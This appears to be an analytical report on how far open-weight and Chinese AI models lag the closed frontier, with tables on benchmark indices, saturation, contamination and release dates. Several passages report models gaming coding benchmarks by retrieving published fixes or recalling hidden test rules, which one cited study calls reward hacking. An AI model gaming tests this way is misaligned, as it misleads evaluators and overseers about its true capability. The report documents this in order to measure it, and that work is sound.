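- Google matched o3 after 216 days.

The leader has therefore usually been about three months ahead of its nearest rival. This is a forward-looking lag, so it is not directly comparable with the backward-looking lags of xAI and Meta. It also depends on very small score differences. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, and Anthropic did not pass that score until April. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

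Sometimes the top models' scores are too close to tell which is first. The news site ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro and led by one point. In the July edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, and in September Fable 5 was ahead again by 0.8.

The leading company can also differ by field, so a follower's lag in each field may be measured against a different company. Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page listing that researcher's work, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. At 14 points a year, Astra's lead is less than two months. Astra also led in mathematics, with a record score of 170, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

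### China and the United States

Every model to lead the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI estimated a similar lag of eight months in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Judging by its shortest and longest lags, Epoch AI seems to have measured the time from each American record to the first Chinese model that matched it. DeepSeek-V2 roughly matched GPT-4 after 14 months, and DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-mini after just over four months. Measured at its own release, DeepSeek-R1 was only 1.1 months behind, less than Epoch AI's shortest lag.

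The same count can be continued with the September 2026 scores, starting with o3.

| American record | First Chinese model to match it | Months |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

The average is again seven months, so on this measure China had neither caught up nor fallen further behind. The later lags are somewhat shorter, but this is weak evidence of catching up, because the list excludes records that no Chinese model has matched. GPT-5.4 Pro's, for example, had gone unmatched for almost six months by 1 September.

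Epoch AI's published averages for 2023 to 2025 make China look much further behind than open-weight models, with a US–China lag of seven months and an open-weight lag of three. A small part of the difference comes from which models are in each group. In 2024, the leading open-weight models included Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and no Chinese model matched its score until Qwen2.5-72B came out eight weeks later.

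The matching rule probably accounts for most of the remaining difference, since the three-month figure counts near-ties as matches. When both are measured with the strict count in the table above, the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag have been nearly equal since 2025. Leaving out closed Chinese models changes the match for Gemini 3 Pro from Qwen3.7-Max to Kimi K3, which took 7.9 months to match it, and raises the overall average lag by less than half a month.

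The estimated lag for Kimi K3 alone also depends on the rule and the index used. scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag of a model whose score falls between those of two American models: from the American model just above it, from the one just below it, or from a smooth trend line through the record-setting models.

| Index | From the model above | From the model below | From trend lines |
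|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 months | 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI | 4.4 months | 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

scaling01 prefers trend lines, because they treat leader and follower alike and show whether the lag is changing. Their weakness is that they hide sudden breaks, so they would understate Kimi K3's progress if it marked a real acceleration. The ECI row used a provisional score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's later score of 157.3 still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lags in the first two columns stay the same.

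Extending the trend lines for the two indices also gives opposite forecasts. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would never catch up on the ECI. Both forecasts assume that past rates of progress will continue for years, so neither is strong evidence about 2027.

### Votes, ratings and percentages

Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one on a public leaderboard based on users' votes, which makes China look almost level.

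LM Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, is a leaderboard of this kind. A statistical model gives each AI model a rating, R, chosen so that the ratings predict the votes as well as possible. The usual formula has the same chess-style scale as CAISI's ratings, but the models compete against each other instead of against tasks:

chance that users prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

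The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so if the website added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted votes would stay the same but the percentage gaps would shrink. If the best American model has 1,500 points, a model 2.7% behind it has about 1,460, and users should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8%.

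The ECI has the same property, and Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number. In the September data, Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 by 3.2% on the ECI, but by about 7% on the raw scale from which Epoch AI derives the ECI.

Converting a rating gap into months also requires knowing how fast the leaders' ratings rise. In Epoch AI's 2025 study, the LM Arena frontier gained 80 points a year. At that rate, a 40-point gap is about six months, or three if ratings rise twice as fast. A gap of 2.7% is therefore compatible with the seven-month lag on the ECI.

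A 56% preference can also hide a clear difference in capability, as it did with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, and voters then choose by style or almost at random. These votes narrow the gap in ratings even if one model is much better at hard tasks.

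## How benchmark choice, saturation and contamination change the estimates

An estimated lag depends strongly on the choice of tests. In CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the same nine tests, GLM-5.2 is nearly level with GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but far behind it at rewriting programs in another language.

| Test | Field | Public | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
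| SMT 2025 | mathematics | yes | 97.8% | 98.7% | 0.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | yes | 95.5% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | yes | 98.6% | 100% | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | science | yes | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |
| FrontierScience | science | yes | 74.5% | 79.0% | 4.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software | yes | 75.3% | 81.0% | 5.7 |
| ExploitBench | cyber | yes | 21.4% | 40.7% | 19.3 |
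| CTF-Archive Diamond | cyber | yes | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 |
| PortBench | software | no | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 |

The gap on PortBench is 40 times the gap on SMT 2025, a set of 58 problems based on the Stanford Math Tournament. PortBench is the only one of the nine tests that is not public, but that cannot fully explain the larger gap, because GLM-5.2 trails by 31 points on CTF-Archive, which is public.

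### How the weights change the answer

Suppose an index averages only SMT 2025 and PortBench, with a weight of w on PortBench and 1 − w on SMT 2025. GLM-5.2 then trails GPT-5.5 by 0.9 + 35.4w points, which ranges from 0.9 points on SMT 2025 alone to 36.3 on PortBench alone. As w increases, GLM-5.2 also falls from ahead of Opus 4.8 to behind it. Opus 4.8 scored 95.7% on SMT 2025 and 60.7% on PortBench.

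| Weight of PortBench | GLM-5.2 compared with GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 compared with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 points behind | 2.1 points ahead |
| 10% | 4.4 behind | level |
| 25% | 9.8 behind | 3.2 behind |
| 50% | 18.6 behind | 8.5 behind |
| 100% | 36.3 behind | 19.0 behind |

The lag in months also depends on PortBench's weight in the index. Opus 4.6, released a little over four months before GLM-5.2, scored 94% on SMT 2025 and 60% on PortBench in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If PortBench makes up more than about 17% of the index, Opus 4.6 scores higher than GLM-5.2, so the lag is at least four months. With a smaller weight, GLM-5.2 scores higher and the lag can be shorter.

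Real indices contain more tests, but the weight of each test matters in the same way. With CAISI's equal weighting of domains, the two non-public tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, made up 30% of the current suite for V4 Pro. Without ARC-AGI-2, the non-public share for GLM-5.2 would be 12.5%.

### How saturation hides a difference in ability

When models score close to the maximum on a test, they look more alike than they are. CAISI's formula measures ability in logits, and a difference of one logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. If a model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model one logit better solves 73%. If the weaker model solves 95%, the better one solves 98%.

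The first gap is 23 points, and the second is 3 points, which is easily within sampling error. With one answer per question, a test would need about 35 questions for the first gap to be twice its standard error, and about 275 for the second. The three mathematics tests have 30, 55 and 58 questions.

The next table shows some of the gaps between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in logits. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from CAISI's standard errors. They are approximate, partly because SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench give partial credit.

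| Test | Gap in logits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| FrontierScience | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.3 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| PortBench | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

The SMT 2025 result is consistent with no difference between the models, but also with a difference as large as the one on PortBench, so it is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 had caught up in mathematics. FrontierScience is more informative because both models score well below the maximum and the gap is still small. GLM-5.2 does seem closer to GPT-5.5 in science than in cyber or in rewriting programs.

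Saturation also distorts lags measured by when models first cross a score threshold. Going from 50% to 55% takes a gain of 0.2 logits, while going from 90% to 95% takes 0.75. Even if closed models improve steadily, they cross the highest thresholds at long intervals, and chance has more influence on which one crosses first. On SMT 2025, GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview, a much stronger model in most of CAISI's tests. GPT-5.5 had reached GLM-5.2's score only eight weeks earlier, so the lag on this test is about two months, compared with more than four on PortBench. The SMT 2025 lag would be longer if a closed model missing from the table reached that score before GPT-5.5.

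Once closed models score near 100% on a benchmark, there are no higher thresholds for measuring their later progress, and open-weight models eventually reach the same scores. The measured lags are still correct for the levels they cover, but they describe an earlier stage of the competition. If researchers count near-ties as matches, a saturated benchmark can even give a lag of zero.

Saturated tests narrow the gaps between models in a simple average. GLM-5.2 is on average 11.6 points behind GPT-5.5 across all nine tests, and 16.9 points behind when the three mathematics tests are excluded. Fitted indices such as the ECI largely avoid this problem because their S-shaped curve is almost flat near the top, so scoring 97% instead of 98% hardly changes a model's estimated ability. But a model with results mainly on saturated tests has a very uncertain index score, and a rule that counts near-ties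 would put it closer to the frontier.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of CORE-Bench, observes that the best agents on many widely used tests are often statistically indistinguishable. Testers can respond by adding harder tasks, using many more tasks or reporting results on a difficult subset separately. They also need to check that a perfect score is possible.

### Broken tasks and false ceilings

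If a test rejects correct answers, scores can level off well below 100%. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from problems reported in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit prompted by slowing progress, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features the description had left out. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the tasks that were not audited.

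Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which describes how it runs the test, gives an earlier error estimate of 5 to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If 10% of the score is out of reach for a model that solves every task properly, GPT-5.5's 81.0% is 90% of the achievable maximum and GLM-5.2's 75.3% is 84%. The gap between them then grows from 0.3 to 0.6 logits. An index calculated with a maximum of 100% would therefore underestimate the closed model's lead.

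Some tests are also too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reran agents' submitted solutions. The scores of the top five agents fell by 14.56 points on average. The falls were uneven enough that all of the top 30 agents changed rank, and the leader dropped to fifth. The order in which models crossed a threshold, which estimates of the lag depend on, is therefore doubtful wherever their scores were close.

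OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its automated review found 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers, five per task, found 249.

Those 249 tasks are 34% of the benchmark. For 9% of the benchmark, the main fault was that the tests let incomplete solutions pass. In most of the other 25%, a correct solution is likely to fail, so a model that worked only from the instructions should score little above 75%. The best models scored 80.3%, which suggests that they passed some broken tasks by guessing what the tests required, remembering the original fix or looking it up.

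Dan, Da and colleagues published a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, in October 2026. They fixed 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks. Whenever they corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original solved the task from the new text alone. The new version also has a subset of 51 hard tasks.

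| Model | Kind | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 94.9% | 58.8% |

Kimi K3 failed about 16 tasks and Opus 5 about four, although their scores differ by only 1.9 points, or about 1.4 logits. The difference is fairly credible because the benchmark has enough tasks that the models' 95% intervals barely overlap (96.0 to 98.5 for Kimi K3 and 98.4 to 99.8 for Opus 5).

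Scores vary much more between models on the hard subset, but they are imprecise because it has only 51 tasks. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single task, and Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 94%. Still, the subset shows that Gemini 3.8 Flash is much weaker than Kimi K3 on difficult tasks, though it trails by less than three points on the full set.

### Who benefits from contamination?

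Contamination changes the lag only if it helps open-weight models more than closed ones, or the reverse.

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by writing a new test that closely resembles an old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. Other people asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. People also solved problems from the two sets at about the same speed.

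Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The open-weight Phi models and most Mistral models did worse in almost every version and size, while the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to drop more. In 2024, then, contamination or similar overfitting made some open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they were.

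Zhang and colleagues think strong models can probably solve such problems whether or not they have seen them, so the closed developers had not necessarily kept the test out of their training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

Closed models had clearly seen parts of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In another case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. OpenAI did not question any open-weight models, so the audit cannot show whether closed or open-weight models benefited more from having seen the tasks.

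### Evidence from late 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined recent Chinese models in two ways. The first used MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a newer software benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an earlier article on DeepSWE and similar benchmarks, had described their tasks as unlikely to be in training data.

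These drops cannot be used to correct the estimated lag, because the paper did not test any closed models in the same way. The changes may make the tasks harder for any model. If a closed model's score also fell by 15 points, the gap would stay the same.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows more specific signs of contamination. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but does not specify vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, the model produced all four ranges that the hidden tests check. During normal attempts, its output referred to hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Raschka's estimate of a 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro may be too low, to the extent that the underlying index includes tests the model was exposed to in training.

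The paper's second method tested for memorised questions in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers.

| Base model | HumanEval questions reproduced | GSM8K questions reproduced | Average score | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
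|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Tencent's Hy3 preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The averages cover 20 benchmarks. ERNIE has the highest original score and the lowest corrected one. The correction can lower a score too much, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. It can also miss some contamination, because it counts only exact copies.

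Contamination thus varies greatly among open-weight developers. DeepSeek has led the open-weight models more often than the other three and shows little contamination, so memorised answers probably do not explain why it scores close to the best closed models on older tests. Outsiders cannot run the same test on closed developers' base models because those companies do not publish them.

### Looking up the answer

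A model can also find the answer during the test, even if its training data is not contaminated. Tasks taken from public software have a published fix, which an agent may look up on the internet or in the project's history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions this way.

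*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026), which summarizes another repair of the benchmark, reports that GLM-5.2 lost 21.48 points on SWE-Bench Pro when testers blocked such shortcuts. The best score had been rising by about seven points a month, so an error of this size would make the lag look about three months shorter if closed models' scores were not inflated.

Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions on the same benchmark. Dan and colleagues report that an unnamed frontier model copied published solutions on 351 tasks, and that only 237 of these successes held up without access to GitHub. Looking up answers therefore makes the old scores unreliable, but it could either lengthen or shorten the estimated lag.

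In version 2, agents can connect only to the model itself, and the software's history no longer contains the fix. Kimi K3 still came within two points of the best closed model, so open-weight models' good coding results do not depend on looking up answers during the test. The models may still have benefited from seeing the tasks in training, since the tasks are public.

### Why are lags longer on private tests?

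The study of 17 benchmarks found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. If open-weight developers train more heavily for public tests, the private-test estimate is closer to the truth. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects assumes that Chinese companies focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. But he calls it naive to explain their results by overfitting alone, and considers the models strong.

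SWE-rebench, which keeps adding recent software problems so that models cannot have trained on them, supports his view for coding. In its December 2025 results, the open-weight GLM-4.7 ranked alongside OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1-codex. If contamination were the main reason for open-weight models' high coding scores, GLM-4.7 should have ranked much lower.

Subject matter may also explain why open-weight models trail further on private tests. Many of these tests involve unfamiliar puzzles, which open-weight models may be weaker at even without any difference in contamination. Public tests are also older on average, so more of them are saturated. CAISI's results support both points. GLM-5.2 trails badly on the public CTF-Archive, and its smallest gaps are on mathematics tests that are nearly saturated.

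Private tests can also make the lag look too long. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, which may give its models an advantage. To test closed models on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, testers have to send the private tasks through the developers' interfaces, and the developers could store them. If closed models benefited from such access, they passed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have. FrontierMath, its hardest tier and the two ARC sets are four of the study's eight private benchmarks.

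This exposure probably does not explain the whole difference, because open-weight models also did badly on WeirdML and PortBench. The testers had to send those private tasks to closed developers too, but there is no evidence that any developer trained on them.

Even private tests may overrate a model that has trained heavily on public ones, if their format is familiar. In an experiment described in *Gaperon* (2025), models deliberately trained on benchmark questions also improved on some tests that were not in the training data, by up to 17 points on the medical test CareQA. However, an automatic judge rated their short stories lower for coherence, style and originality.

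Training for public tests is the most likely reason for part of the difference, but the evidence does not show how much. To measure this directly, researchers would need a new version of a public test, as with GSM1k, and a series of open-weight and closed models with known release dates. They could then calculate the lag on both versions. Any difference in lag would come from exposure to the old questions, since subject and difficulty would be the same.

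### Other measurement biases

The test conditions themselves can favour one group.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimated lag | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outside hosting of open-weight models | too long | unknown |
| Compressed version of an open-weight model | too long | small in CAISI's checks |
| No developer-recommended prompt for an open-weight model | too long | 5 to 10% on mathematics for GLM-5.2 |
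| Little effort to get the best from open-weight models | too long | slight, according to AISI |
| Safeguards off for closed models only | longer than the public would experience | unknown |
| Different harnesses | either way | several points |
| Closed model missing from the test | too short | varies |
| Open-weight model missing from the test | too long | varies |
| Lucky first crossings | too long if testers run more closed models | about a month in the example below |

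Even a simple prompt can change the estimated lag. The Z.ai prompt in CAISI's mathematics tests asks only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. The scores of GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro match those from the earlier evaluation, so CAISI probably used this prompt only for GLM-5.2. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have scored about 93% or less on SMT 2025, below Opus 4.6's 94%, and its lag on that test would have been more than four months instead of two.

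Compression probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's performance, because CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond using the 8-bit version.

Refusals had little effect on AISI's cyber results. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, mainly when asked to analyse compiled programs, and AISI got round this by repeating the request a few times.

CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters. This made the comparison a fair measure of capability, because open-weight models have no such filters when users run them on their own computers. All the models could still refuse tasks as they had learned to in training. In a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused, so refusals probably did not lower its score on that benchmark.

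Harnesses change over time as well as between testers. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved the tools, environments and token limits in its version of SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It retested key models and now shows only the new results by default. Comparing a new open-weight model with closed models' old scores would have made the estimated lag too short, because the open-weight model would have seemed to match more recent closed models than it really did.

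Models may also perform better in their developers' own tools. Dan and colleagues ran Claude models mostly in Anthropic's Claude Code and open-weight models in a simple agent program. But when they compared agent programs, the choice affected the cost of open-weight models more than their accuracy.

Measuring the lag from the first model in each group to pass a threshold introduces a purely statistical error. That model's score is often too high by chance, and this is more likely in a group with more models. Suppose testers run five equally good closed models and two equally good open-weight ones on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.6 points each. On average, the best closed score will be 3.0 points too high and the best open-weight score 1.5 points too high. Anthropic's best score on that test rose by 18 points a year in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, the 1.5-point difference adds about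 a month to the estimated lag. A fitted index reduces this error because it combines all of a model's results, so one lucky score has less influence.

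## Restricted models, release dates and gaps not yet closed

By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed model when its weights came out. With other reasonable dates, its lag on the same index could be 84 to 111 days. The result depends on the date from which each model is counted and on whether the comparison includes closed models that only selected customers can use.

### From training to public release

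A developer's own staff can start using a model once training ends. Selected testers or customers may get access next, and then the general public. An open-weight developer also posts the weights, sometimes after offering the model as a paid service. Outsiders rarely learn when training ended or when staff began using a model, so studies of the lag rely on the later dates.

| Model | Earlier date | Later date | Days between |
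|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 December 2024, announcement | 16 April 2025, public release | 117 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, access for partners | 9 June 2026, public release of Claude Fable 5 | 63 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026, launch | 27 July 2026, promised date for the weights | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026, announcement | later in August 2026, release | at most 17 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026, paid service | 4 November 2026, weights | 12 |

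Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and did not plan a public release, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. Anthropic released a later model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. Buntz (2026) reports in *How Claude Fable 5 stacks up against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5* that Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but passes most requests that mention cybersecurity or biology to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The public and restricted services therefore differ in capability in those two fields.

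OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026, beginning with selected customers, so its starting date also depends on whose access counts.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 before posting its weights, and TechInformed confirms that the weights followed. The dates for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 to 14 August. At first, only selected security partners had access. Kumari puts the release in August, and if this refers to the weights, the delay was at most 17 days. GLM-5.3 also shows why the date of training can be unclear. Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and attributes every improvement to further training. The base model was therefore at least two months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

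### Kimi K3 under different dates

Raschka measures the gap from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. If Moonshot AI posted Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, as it had promised, the model's 95-day gap began on 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

One could also start with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners received 16 days before GPT-5.5 came out. Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on seven of the eight tests in R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*, although the test conditions were not always the same. If it would also have scored at least as high on Raschka's index, there are four possible lags for Kimi K3:

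| End of the count | From GPT-5.5, public on 23 April | From Mythos Preview, restricted on 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on 16 July | 84 days | 100 days |
| Weights on 27 July | 95 days | 111 days |

The right choice depends on what the figure is for. A customer who uses both kinds of model through a paid service would count from public release to launch, which gives 84 days. A defender with early access to Mythos Preview, worried about attackers running copies that nobody can monitor, would count 111 days. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

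The choice of release date matters most when the lag is short. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind counting to the release of its weights, and 52 days behind counting to the opening of its paid service. The 12-day difference is almost a fifth of the longer figure, but would be only about 5% of an eight-month lag.

Whether a lag is counted from a model's announcement or its release can matter even when the lag is long. Kimi K2.5 matched o3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) 9.4 months after OpenAI released o3. OpenAI had announced o3 almost four months before releasing it, so the lag is 13.2 months when counted from the announcement. That figure may be too high, because OpenAI could have improved the model between announcement and release.

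### Does holding models back make the lag look too short?

Epoch AI warns that its estimates of the lag may be too short because leading closed developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Whether this affects a backward-looking lag depends on the level the open-weight model has reached.

CAISI compared only publicly released models when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Mythos Preview already existed by then, but including it would only widen the score gap between V4 Pro and the best closed model. The lag would not change, because V4 Pro was at the level of GPT-5, which had come out eight months before Mythos Preview.

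The same thing happened in November, when Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 five days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). Fable 5.2 raised the closed frontier, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's backward-looking lag was still measured from the release of Fable 5.1.

Holding models back does shorten the measured lag if a closed developer had reached the open-weight model's level privately before any public model did. The open-weight developer's own delay has the opposite effect:

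measured lag = lag between finished models + open-weight developer's delay − closed developer's delay

If both developers wait two months, the delays cancel out. If the closed developer waits 63 days and the open-weight developer 12, the measured lag is 51 days too short. If the closed developer instead waits 117 days, as OpenAI did with o3, the measured lag is 105 days too short. These examples cover only the time after each model became known outside the company. Private use before that could make the error larger or smaller.

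The public probably waited between two and nine weeks for a model that matched the general capability of the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 158.3 points on its own version of the capability index, according to R&D World. GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 days later, scored 159.4 in Epoch AI's May table. But Anthropic's scale may run about two points lower, because it puts Claude Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Epoch AI puts it at 156.2. Adding that difference would raise Mythos Preview to about 160.4, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and the wait might then have been 63 days, until Fable 5 came out. This comparison is rough because Anthropic calculated its scores from a small set of results.

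Those weeks would shorten the lag only for open-weight models that reach this level. The effect on earlier models depends on how long the developers of GPT-5 and similar models used them privately, which none of these dates shows. Epoch AI's table lists pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, so some testers had the model before the public did, but the table gives only the public release date.

R&D World suggests that a shortage of computing power, as well as safety concerns, shaped Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview. That spring, OpenAI shut down its video service Sora and said it needed the chips for other work, including an unreleased model. If chip shortages are a major cause of delays, the time between private and public use could change with supply, so past delays would be a poor guide to future ones.

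Open-weight developers also hold back capability. Moonshot AI removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's own cyber test, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so it failed twice as many tasks. Nobody has independently verified these results. If they are right, measuring the cyber lag from the released weights would overstate how far behind Moonshot AI itself is.

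### Counting the gaps that are still open

Backward-looking lags leave out every level that no open-weight model has reached. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients survived for at least a certain time. Such observations are called censored, and survival analysis is a set of methods for including them.

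The table applies the method to the ECI scores of 1 September 2026. It lists each record a closed model has set since o3 and how long an open-weight model took to match it, not counting near-ties.

| Closed model | Months until matched |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 7.1 |
| o3-pro | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.9 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 |
| o3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | more than 5.9 |
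| GPT-5.5 Pro | more than 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | more than 2.8 |

The seven completed lags average 7.3 months. The other three were still growing, so treating them as complete would wrongly lower the average to 6.4 months.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, uses each record only for as long as researchers could observe it. Eight of the ten records stood for at least 5.3 months. An open-weight model matched one of them at that point, so the estimated share still unmatched is 7/8, or 88%. GPT-5.4 Pro drops out of the calculation at 5.9 months, leaving six records. Open-weight models matched one of these at 6.0 months, so the share falls to 7/8 × 5/6, or 73%. It falls to 58% at 7.1 months and 44% at 7.6.

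The estimated median is therefore 7.6 months, the same as for the completed lags alone, and the average rises only from 7.3 to 7.4 months. The three unfinished gaps hardly change the result because each was still shorter than most of the completed lags.

The estimate rests on little data, since only three open-weight models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K3, account for all seven completed lags. It also assumes that open-weight developers will match the newest records about as quickly as they matched earlier ones of the same age. AISI warns against assuming this for the April 2026 jumps in cyber. If those jumps are harder to copy, the gaps still open will last longer than the completed ones did.

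### Had open-weight models reached the April level by December?

On Raschka's index, open-weight models had passed GPT-5.5 by early December 2026. Kimi K3 reached GPT-5.5's level in July, if its weights were released on the promised date. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher in November, at a level closed models first reached with Fable 5.1 in September. The series includes only those closed models that are publicly available, so it excludes Mythos Preview.

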